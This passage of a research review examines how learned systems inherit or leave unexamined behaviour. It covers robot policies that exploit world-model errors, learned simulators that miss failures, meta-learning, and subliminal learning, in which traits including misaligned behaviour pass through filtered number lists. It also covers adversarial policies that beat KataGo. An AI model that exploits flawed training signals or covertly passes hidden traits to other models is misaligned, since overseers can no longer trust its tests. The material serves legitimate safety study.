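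Considering fewer plans would help. If the robot compared the careful grasp with nine of the other plans, chosen at random, it would pick a useless plan only about 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent if it chose 99 others. Self-play game agents avoid this problem when they practise with the exact rules, but nobody can write down exact rules for how a robot's hand and a box interact.

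In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a humanoid robot to lift a box by its handle. The training took place entirely inside a world model learned from 16.5 hours of recordings of the real robot, and the policy learned to exploit the model's errors. In one simulated episode, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it as if pulled by an invisible force.

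The team then ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and used the recordings to correct the world model. After seven rounds and 4.4 hours of extra data, the final policy lifted the real box in eight of ten attempts, compared with seven for a policy trained by imitation. A policy trained with only a smaller, less accurate world model never succeeded.

The policy and the part of the world model that predicts movement were both trained from scratch, so this kind of failure does not require pretraining on web data. The world model still acted as a strong prior for the policy, because it determined which actions would be rewarded. Correcting the world model removed the errors that training this policy had exposed, but training a policy for another task might expose different ones.

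Developers can partly predict where a world model will make errors. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated where it had little data. Given an unfamiliar maze, for example, such a model might put the robot in the right place but draw the walls of a maze it had seen in training. They also found that signs of instability in the model's predictions tracked its errors, so developers could use these signs to decide where to collect more data.

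### Testing a policy inside a learned simulator

Trials on real robots are slow and sometimes dangerous, so developers have begun to test policies inside world models. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the resulting camera images, and the policy responds to them.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) shows how useful a world model can be for testing robots. The team adapted Veo, a video-generation model, and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight policies accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. The team also used edited images to simulate hazardous scenes. In one, a robot told to grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still inside. The team rebuilt these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour.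 However, rebuilding scenes where the model predicted a failure can't reveal the failures it missed.

Other studies also report good agreement on average. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates, using a world model that learned from a robot's unsupervised play. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 for six policies, but in that test the world model received actions that each policy had already taken, so the policies never had to respond to a faulty image. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its model preserved the ranking of policies, but that realistic contact with objects remained difficult to simulate.

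A simulator that ranks policies well may still fail to identify the conditions in which a policy fails. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WorldFailBench* with seven world models, using a conventional simulator as the reference. They chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a small change, such as turning an object, made a policy much less reliable. The world models underestimated the drop in reliability in 400 of 420 comparisons.

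In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success from 100 per cent to zero. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Rerunning the conventional simulator reproduced the changes almost exactly, so they were probably not due to chance.

World models can predict success for actions that fail, partly because demonstrations mostly show success. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a world model that generated a video of a robot lifting a milk carton when the robot had failed to lift it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured the problem in released models. On one set of simulated tasks, a model predicted success for 79 per cent of the action sequences that had failed when the team ran them. On another set, it predicted success for only 2.5 per cent of the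 failed sequences, but it also predicted failure for 99.7 per cent of the successful ones. On both sets, it was no better than chance at telling success from failure.

Xu and colleagues explain how the data permit this. Suppose the recordings contain only one action for each situation x, given by a = π(x). For any model f(x, a) that predicts the outcome of an action, there is another model

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

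that ignores the action and fits the recordings equally well. The recordings therefore cannot show whether a different action would have failed. This is the same kind of gap as an open direction in a linear model. A trained network may still fill it correctly, using what it has learned from related situations.

The remedy is to record different actions in the same situation. Xu and colleagues altered successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, and ran the new versions to see which failed. After they fine-tuned the model on the results, it predicted success for 30 per cent of failed sequences on the first set of tasks, compared with 80 per cent after the same amount of training on the original data. Across four such models, the average was 38 per cent. But in the main comparison, the model wrongly marked 38 per cent of successful sequences as failures, up from 31 per cent.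 *DreamTrue* (2026) also trained on alternative actions and reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

Testing is especially difficult when the policy and the simulator learned from the same recordings, because both may go wrong in the same situations. Suppose a policy fails in 5 per cent of situations and a simulator predicts the wrong outcome in 10 per cent. If the errors are independent, the simulator misses a tenth of the failures, or 0.5 per cent of all situations. But if it wrongly predicts success in 80 per cent of the situations where the policy fails, it misses 4 per cent, eight times as many. A tester could not distinguish the two cases by the simulator's overall accuracy, which is 90 per cent in both.

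The overlap can be complete, as in Cosmos Policy, one of the systems Xu and colleagues tested, which uses a single network to choose actions and predict their results. Researchers could measure the risk directly by comparing two equally accurate simulators, one trained on the policy's own demonstrations and one on independent recordings.

A developer can run a policy in 10,000 kitchens generated by a learned simulator and count them all as tested, but where the simulator gets the physics wrong, the test reveals little about how the real robot would behave. To find the failures the simulator misses, developers need to test the real robot in situations where the simulator predicts success, particularly those for which the policy and the simulator both had little data.

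## What do meta-learned and shared initializations carry over?

Most habits that robots pick up from demonstrations are side effects. In meta-learning, by contrast, developers deliberately train the starting weights to supply almost everything that a few examples of a new task leave out.

### Training a network to be easy to fine-tune

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known method, MAML. Its inner loop takes a copy of the starting weights θ and fine-tunes it on a few examples from task i:

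θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ).

Here Lᵢ is the error on the task, ∇Lᵢ is its gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest), and α is the step size. The outer loop measures how well each adapted copy does on fresh examples from its own task, then changes the starting weights to reduce the total error:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′),

where β is a second step size and the gradient is with respect to θ. The starting weights don't have to do well on any task themselves, as long as a step or two of fine-tuning from them does.

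In the paper's simplest example, each task is a sine wave, and the network has to predict the whole wave from a few points. Meta-training used waves with amplitudes from 0.1 to 5 and phases from 0 to π. Afterwards, the network could adapt to a new wave from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it could fill in the other half. The points alone don't determine the wave there, so the network must have relied on what its starting weights encoded about waves. A network pretrained on the same waves in the ordinary way overfitted the few points, probably because it had learned a compromise between many conflicting waves.

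*Meta-Learning and Universality* (Finn and Levine, 2017) tested MAML on sine waves outside the training range, with amplitudes from 5 to 10 or phases from π to 2π. MAML did better than two methods in which a network takes the examples as input and is not trained further. Extra steps of gradient descent kept improving MAML's answers, especially on the unfamiliar waves. This makes sense because gradient descent reduces the error on the new points even when the starting weights fit them poorly.

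However, these waves were still similar to the familiar ones. Shifting a sine wave by π turns it upside down, so the unfamiliar phases were familiar waves inverted. *Learning to Forget for Meta-Learning* (2019) changed amplitude, frequency and phase together, with no overlap between training and evaluation. Plain MAML fitted these waves less well than a version designed to forget part of its starting weights, which suggests that some of what the network carried over was interfering. Both tests used only sine waves. If the five points came from a straight line, a network trained only on sine waves might well predict a curve where there were no points.

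Finn and Levine also proved that for almost any rule that turns a set of examples into answers, there are starting weights from which a single gradient step approximates that rule. The result holds for a deep enough network and a standard measure of error. Two initializations could therefore adapt identically to every task a developer tries but differently to the next one. The proof shows only that such weights exist, and ordinary training may never find them.

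### Features that adaptation leaves alone

Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. When Finn and Levine gave networks one drawing each of 20 new characters, a network with random starting weights soon fitted all 20 drawings but did very badly on new drawings of the same characters. A network initialized with MAML did well on both, and stayed accurate through 100 steps of fine-tuning. MAML's starting weights may help because they let the network change its features quickly to suit each task, or because they already contain features that work for the new task.

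*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) tested this by freezing layers on MiniImageNet. Each task is to tell apart five kinds of object absent from meta-training, so random guessing would score 20 per cent.

| What adapts to the new task | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Last layer only, after normal MAML training | 46.3% | 61.0% |
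| Last layer only, in both training and testing | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Nothing | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| Nothing, with random untrained features | 32.9% | 43.2% |

In the version where nothing adapts, the researchers removed the last layer and classified each new picture by how closely its features matched those of the examples. Adapting every layer improved accuracy by at most about two percentage points, and it hardly changed the features below the last layer. The similarity between those features before and after adaptation was above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.5 for the last layer.

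In the Omniglot version, adapting only the last layer leaves about 99 per cent of the network's weights unchanged, since the layer sizes imply that this layer has about 1,300 of roughly 113,000 weights. The last layer also keeps part of its starting state. It takes 64 features as input, and one example of each of 20 characters can determine its weights along at most 20 directions in that feature space. By the theorem on starting weights, the weights keep their initial values along the remaining directions, of which there are at least 44.

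The last layer determines how each feature affects the output, so this doesn't mean that 99 per cent of the behaviour stays the same. But an inherited fault in the features, such as a failure to detect thin strokes, would affect every task, because a new last layer could not restore information that the earlier layers had discarded.

Raghu and colleagues note that they mainly used standard benchmarks, where new tasks closely resemble the old ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reviews later work on tasks from a different dataset. In that work, BOIL, which adapts the earlier layers and keeps the last one fixed, did better than both MAML and adapting the last layer alone. So when tasks are unfamiliar, a network may most need to change the features it could most safely reuse on familiar ones.

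### Meta-learners that ignore the new examples

A meta-learned network can also fail to learn from the examples at all. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, give the case of a network that has to judge how far an object has turned from its standard position. The examples for each object show where that position is. But if meta-training covers only 50 objects, the network can memorise all 50 standard positions and recognise each object from the picture. It then has no need for the examples. In symbols,

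p(y | x, D, θ) = p(y | x, θ),

where x is the new picture, y the answer and D the examples. When the network meets a new object, its answer comes from the prior even though the developer has supplied the right information.

Developers usually prevent this by shuffling the labels, so that a character is number 3 in one task and number 17 in the next. When Yin and colleagues fixed each character's label on a 20-character Omniglot test, MAML's accuracy on new characters was 7.8 per cent, barely above the 5 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 83.3 per cent when they penalised information stored in the weights that don't adapt, which discourages memorising in favour of using the examples. Ordinary weight decay helped only a little on the object task.

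Training scores can hide the problem. On the object task, networks that did not use the examples had lower training error than networks that did. High accuracy on the training tasks before the network is given any examples is a more telling sign. Yin and colleagues imagine a system that suggests prescriptions and should adapt to each patient's history. A system that had memorised its training patients could do very well on them without using the history of any new patient. A doctor who entered a new patient's bad reaction to a drug might reasonably, but wrongly, assume that the system had taken it into account.

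### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

MAML prepares one set of starting weights for many tasks. Companies do something similar when they build many products on one base model or train a new model on an older one's output. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that such models can pass traits to each other through data that seem unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning.

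*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to have a trait, such as loving cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that refers to the trait, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning. As a control, the researchers train other students on numbers from a teacher given a neutral instruction.

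Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for some animal preferences in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. It also occurs when students train on computer code or written reasoning, and students have acquired traits including misaligned behaviour.

Cloud and colleagues used two controls to find out what carried the trait. The trait did not transfer between models that had started from different weights. Transfer also fell sharply when they shuffled the numbers across a teacher's answers, so the particular numbers were not enough to carry it. Both results suggested that the signal was a pattern specific to one network.

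### Why a shared starting point matters

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its liking for owls is w₁, and the numbers it writes depend on w₁ + w₂. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises w₁ to 1, which also raises w₁ + w₂ from 0 to 1 and so changes the numbers it writes.

A student that starts at (0, 0) and learns to copy the teacher's number output moves to (0.5, 0.5), because both weights affect that output equally. Its liking for owls rises to 0.5, although none of its training concerned owls. A student that starts at (0, 2) has a number output of 2, so matching the teacher lowers both weights by 0.5, and its liking for owls falls to −0.5.

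Cloud and colleagues' theorem covers the case where both start from the same weights. If the teacher has taken one small step of gradient descent, then a small step by the student towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all, will not move it away from what the teacher learned. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, set out closely related algebra. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J describe how much each weight affects the outputs that the student copies. The student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

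ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. If the starting weights differ, the student's error also includes the difference between the two starts, and the guarantee disappears. The theorem doesn't say how large the effect will be, or that it will last over thousands of steps.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the many-step case with MNIST digits, running the experiment 100 times. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on the digits, using only the first ten outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of pure noise. It then classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, though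 single runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

The student's steps overlapped very little with the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average similarity of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. When Kitkana and Arora removed this overlap at each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but the student matched the three outputs just as well. It was therefore impossible to tell from the training score whether the student was also learning to read digits.

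### Is the shared starting point necessary?

Li and colleagues found that shared starting weights were strictly necessary in the digit experiment. For language models, the evidence changed during 2026. Blank and colleagues explained the effect with a steering vector, in which the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in one main direction and the student learns a similar shift. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. A direction that represents "cats" in one network may not represent anything in another, which would explain why transfer between models failed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also concluded that shared initialization was required.

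Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then found transfer without it. They used Pythia, a family of small open models with versions that differ only in their random starting weights or the order of their pretraining data. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student had.

| Teacher and student, 160 million parameters each | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
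|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the result in the last row is far above chance, and some preferences passed between models with different architectures. But the effect was much stronger when both models started fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

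Part of the explanation is that some of the signal was less hidden than it seemed. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. These still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer within the same model in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that other work found transfer between model families when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. Ordinary text can reveal a teacher's preference in many more ways than lists of numbers can.

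Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They found it only with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning, but in a much smaller model, so the question remains open for large ones.

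The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. One Qwen student, fine-tuned with Qwen's default instructions, mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of answers about its preferences when the test used the same instructions. With no instructions, the figure was 13 per cent, close to the 9 per cent baseline. The effect may therefore be less common in practice, but it is also easier to miss. A tester who left out the default instructions would have found almost no effect, even though it was strong when they were included.

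### From small experiments to commercial models

The results on feature reuse and ignored examples come from small networks trained to adapt to many short tasks. Large language models aren't trained this way, so the 99 per cent figure can't be applied to them. But for them too, success after a few examples is weak evidence that the examples taught the skill.

Subliminal learning, which has appeared in commercial models, is a different kind of inheritance. The student acquires the trait from its teacher rather than from pretraining, and it can do so because the two share a starting point. That starting point was random in the digit experiment, so a strong prior is not required. Two systems trained from scratch could be linked in the same way if they began with identical random weights. This seldom happens, but many companies do start from the same pretrained model.

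Pretraining may also make models more susceptible to unintended learning. When Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment on versions of Pythia saved during pretraining, transfer was weak in the early versions and rose sharply in later ones. Early teachers already had near-perfect preferences for their animal, so weak teachers don't explain the difference. The architecture was the same throughout, but the evidence comes from one family of small models.

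There is much less evidence about harm. Most experiments measure a liking for an animal, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that they can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference from one that has become more likely to mention the animal. This distinction matters for harm because a student that favours sabotage is more worrying than one that only mentions it more often.

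The practical risk is greatest when a company trains a new model on the output of an older one built on the same base. Removing bad content from that output may not remove the risk. In a newer method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that this passed on a liking for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, although the text never mentioned bears. Much of the signal was in the probabilities for animal names, which filtering the text doesn't remove.

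Testing the teacher isn't enough to show what a student has acquired either. When Tang and colleagues used first-person instead of third-person statements to give teachers their preference, the teachers' own preference became stronger, but their students picked up less of it. A developer therefore has to test the student, on subjects that its training data never mention.

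## Do systems trained from scratch leave less unexamined?

A system trained from scratch does not inherit personas, stereotypes or habits. It can still behave in ways that nobody has examined, because training on the task also leaves some situations out. The best-studied example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human but for several years had a weakness that a beginner could have avoided.

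### A superhuman player with a blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself, without human games. Its network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. KataGo's developers designed some of the network's inputs by hand, which gave it a prior, but a weak one compared with a pretrained model's.

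In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents to beat KataGo. Each opponent started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of it. The opponent could run KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to its weights. The first opponent won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. Training this opponent took 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. When the researchers added a rule against early passing, the same opponent lost all 1,000 games.

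They then trained a new opponent against the protected version, and it found a different weakness. The new opponent led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits, which is roughly the number of positions the search examined before each move. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

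The opponent played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It beat KataGo only because KataGo misjudged rings of stones. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and then, without computer help, won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

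KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts practised with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness in several years of heavy use before a deliberate search found them.

A comment on *Beyond the Board*, an account of later experiments by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that KataGo had too little data to learn rings well because they are rare in self-play. A system that learns by self-play generates its own training positions, so if neither side tends to build rings, training seldom corrects a mistake about them. Reinforcement learning on a language model has the same limitation with answers the model almost never produces. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes another Go network that misjudged a rare pattern, in which a player gives up several stones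 to capture some in return. The paper also suggests that the training data contained too few examples of this pattern.

Self-play probably produced a few rings, just enough for them to count as exercised. KataGo was also incompetent in these positions, so they add nothing to its count of competent unexamined behaviours, even though it lost the games.

A gap like this does more harm when an opponent is looking for it. Suppose a dangerous ring arises in one ordinary game in 100,000 (an invented figure). Someone who uses KataGo for practice can ignore the problem, but an opponent who can create a ring in nearly every game will win nearly every game. Tests on ordinary games would produce the same high score in both cases.

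### Three attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original opponent soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new opponents against each.

The extra positions did not protect KataGo for long. A new ring attack beat the December 2023 version in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, though *Beyond the Board* reports that this fell to 27 per cent at 65,536. After the developer trained KataGo on positions from that attack, another opponent beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stopped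 it from recapturing. An attack that exploited this weakness beat the December version in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

For the next defence, the team spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo to resist an opponent and training the opponent to win again. The final version of KataGo reliably beat all the earlier opponents. But a new opponent, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defended system's computation, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence had made attacks harder. The opponent from the last round, which had trained for longer, still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits.

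The remaining defence changed the architecture. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small patches of the board, so it might have learned a local rule for whether a group is safe, which would fail on a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from its own games and reached the level of top human players, but a ring attack adapted to it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

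Convolution is not the sole cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since an agent that only plays copies of itself may never discover such attacks. But a network can misjudge rings without any self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was convolutional and the other mixed convolution with transformer layers. The original ring opponent beat the first in 70.4 per cent of games and the second in 23.9 per cent. However, every game in this test began with a ring already on the board, so the result doesn't show how often a network trained on human games would let one form.

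The result also does not show that the mixed network is safe, because Ju and colleagues did not train a new opponent against it. KataGo had also learned to beat the original opponent, but then lost to that opponent's successors. No defence published since appears to have held up against opponents trained to break it.

Results from other games are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in another two-player game, a trained exploiter won more than half its games against agents from every training method tested, although training against varied opponents did help. In Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that an exploiter's average winnings fell from about 1 unit a round against an early self-play agent to about 0.25 against later ones. More self-play can therefore reduce some weaknesses, even though it did not remove this one in Go.

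### The same test score, but different behaviour

KataGo's blind spot involved situations that almost never came up in training. Training can also leave behaviour to chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

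One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, with no neural network. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people I grows at the rate

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I,

where β measures how fast each infected person passes on the disease and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference β − 1/D. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, infections grow by 0.2 a day, and they do so with β = 0.7 and D = 2 as well. Yet the full model predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 4.5 per cent in the second.

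If a developer fits this model by gradient descent, the starting value of D determines which forecast the model produces. A developer who knows from patient records how long people stay infectious can rule out one of the forecasts. That knowledge is a prior, so in this case a stronger prior leaves less of the model's behaviour to chance.

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 networks from scratch on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. They also fine-tuned a larger network on ImageNet 30 times, varying the seed and how they set the starting values of the new weights. This network had been pretrained on a separate collection of about 300 million pictures. They then ran stress tests on both groups to check behaviour the ordinary test doesn't cover. Some tests used digitally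 altered pictures, and one used ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table shows each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Test | 50 networks from scratch | 30 fine-tunings of one pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
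| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The networks trained from scratch had almost the same accuracy on the ordinary test, but their accuracy on pixelated pictures varied about 24 times as much. Choosing the run with the best score on the ordinary test would not have helped much, because that score was only weakly related to accuracy on the altered pictures.

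Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained network varied less on pixelated and brightened pictures, but more on the other three stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten eye-disease classifiers from a single pretrained network, changing only the random seed. The classifiers' performance still varied more on pictures from a type of camera not used in training than on the ordinary test.

Pretraining has a random seed too, and most developers never see its effect because they use a single pretrained model. To measure it, the researchers pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. But the correlation between each model's use of gender and the real share of women in different occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from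 the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations. A company that fine-tunes one BERT model many times and gets consistent results may therefore be seeing a chance outcome of pretraining that all the copies share.

Developers commonly average the models' answers to deal with this kind of variation, but D'Amour (*Revisiting Rashomon*, 2021) notes that when models differ widely on a stress test, their average can do worse than the best of them. To find the best one, a developer must already have the right stress test.

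### Where pretraining helps image models

The pretrained networks in the table were much more accurate on every stress test, but they were also larger and more accurate on ordinary pictures. Researchers use a measure called effective robustness to separate the effect of pretraining from that of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

They first plot many models trained from scratch, with accuracy on ordinary data along one axis and accuracy on changed data along the other. For many kinds of change, the points lie close to a straight line once both scales are suitably stretched. This line gives f, the accuracy on changed data that one would expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. A pretrained model's effective robustness is then

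accuracy on changed data − f(accuracy on ordinary data).

If models trained from scratch that score 80 per cent on ordinary pictures usually score 60 per cent on sketches, a pretrained model that scores 80 per cent on ordinary pictures and 67 per cent on sketches has an effective robustness of 7 points.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues drew such lines using 78 ImageNet models trained from scratch, then compared 55 pretrained models with the lines. Some pretrained models did much better than the line predicted on sketches of the same objects. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble the original, no pretrained model beat the line by more than 1.80 points. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and had learned from two billion captioned pictures.

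The researchers then separated pictures that could plausibly have come from ImageNet from those that could not. For sketches and for artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons, pretraining helped much more on the unfamiliar-looking pictures. On ImageNet-V2, it helped little with either kind, perhaps because the pictures there are harder rather than less familiar.

The team also made artificial changes to the data, and this comparison was closer because all the models had the same architecture. Pretraining helped substantially when the test pictures were upside down or had a tint absent from training. It gave almost no advantage when a tint was correlated with particular classes in training but not in the test, or when only the class frequencies changed. The theorem for linear models predicts this pattern.

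Pretraining can be useful even when effective robustness is zero. If it raises ordinary accuracy, it will usually raise accuracy on changed pictures too, and the measure is designed to exclude that gain. Developers can use the ordinary score of a model trained from scratch to estimate how well it will do on sketches. A pretrained model's ordinary score is a less reliable guide to its performance elsewhere, because the same estimate can be far too low.

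### A language bias found mainly in models trained from scratch

Pretraining may sometimes also protect a model from misleading patterns in the task data. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) looked for models that judge a sentence by single words. In one dataset about whether two sentences contradict each other, 2,368 of the 2,381 training examples containing "nobody" were labelled "contradiction", so a model could learn to give that answer whenever the word appears.

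To detect such habits, the researchers compared a model's accuracy on test examples where a word had its usual label and on those where the word had a different label. They calculated how likely the gap would be if the model's errors were spread at random. On QNLI, a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question, this probability was about 3 in 10⁶¹ for a model trained from scratch. For three pretrained models it was 0.0057, 0.024 and 0.053, which is weak and mixed evidence of bias.

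These probabilities measure how strong the evidence is, not how large the bias is. The model from scratch also had an older architecture, and the researchers trained only one such model on each version of the data. On two other datasets, including the one with "nobody", they found very strong evidence of bias in both kinds of model. The QNLI result is a counterexample to the idea that training from scratch always gives cleaner behaviour, but it isn't evidence that pretraining generally removes this sort of bias.

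### Comparing the two kinds of system

Neither kind of system inherently leaves fewer situations unexamined. The image models trained from scratch and those fine-tuned on ImageNet had the same task data and ordinary test, so their developers had tried them in the same situations. Training from scratch usually requires more task data, which could improve coverage. But KataGo's training used over 15,000 days of computation on a powerful chip and still included too few rings of stones.

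Pretrained systems more often perform well in the situations that remain unexamined, as the sketch and ObjectNet results show. This generality is harmless when it lets a system recognise a chair from an odd angle, but it can also give a language model abilities its developers would have wanted to restrict.

Predictability across runs depends on the behaviour. Repeatedly fine-tuning one pretrained network made accuracy more consistent on some stress tests and less consistent on others. Repeated fine-tuning can also make behaviour inherited from pretraining look more consistent than it is, as the BERT experiment shows. Some inherited behaviour, such as the sensitivity to tennis balls in the CIFAR-10 experiment, is absent from models trained from scratch.

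Systems that share a pretrained model tend to fail together. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, two networks trained from scratch gave different labels to 50.9 per cent of ObjectNet pictures on average, compared with 25.3 per cent for two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Some of this difference arises because the fine-tuned networks made fewer errors. But they also disagreed less relative to their errors, about 53 times for every 100 errors a network made, compared with about 69 for the networks trained from scratch.

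Training from scratch does not make failures independent, though. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network with random, untrained features and found that a small input change designed to harm one such network could triple its error while barely affecting another. The failures of Go programs were less independent. Wang and colleagues' ring opponent, without further training, won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs trained by self-play. It won 2.5 per cent against Tseng and colleagues' transformer at 512 visits. These rates are far below 97 per cent, but remarkable for an opponent that loses to amateurs. Human players who understood the idea adapted it to beat several other leading programs. The programs had separate weights and, in the transformer's case, a different architecture, but they shared a weakness, so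 an attacker who learned it from one had a good start against the rest.

Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of the prior. An experiment that did would train many networks with the same architecture and task data, starting half from random weights and half from several independent pretraining runs, and give them all the same stress tests. Cohen-Wang and colleagues come closest with their tests of artificial changes, but they measured average accuracy on images. Nobody has made a similar comparison for KataGo, and Go has no equivalent of an assistant that learned from billions of pages of human writing.

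The comparison may never be possible for AI assistants, because no developer trains a frontier assistant without pretraining. A network with random weights would have to learn language, facts and reasoning from the post-training data alone, and a version small enough to train that way would be too weak to attempt most of the behaviour being studied. Researchers can compare assistants with different pretraining data, as Tice and colleagues did, and learn which prior is better, but not how an assistant with almost no prior would behave.

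## How can inherited behaviour be examined directly?

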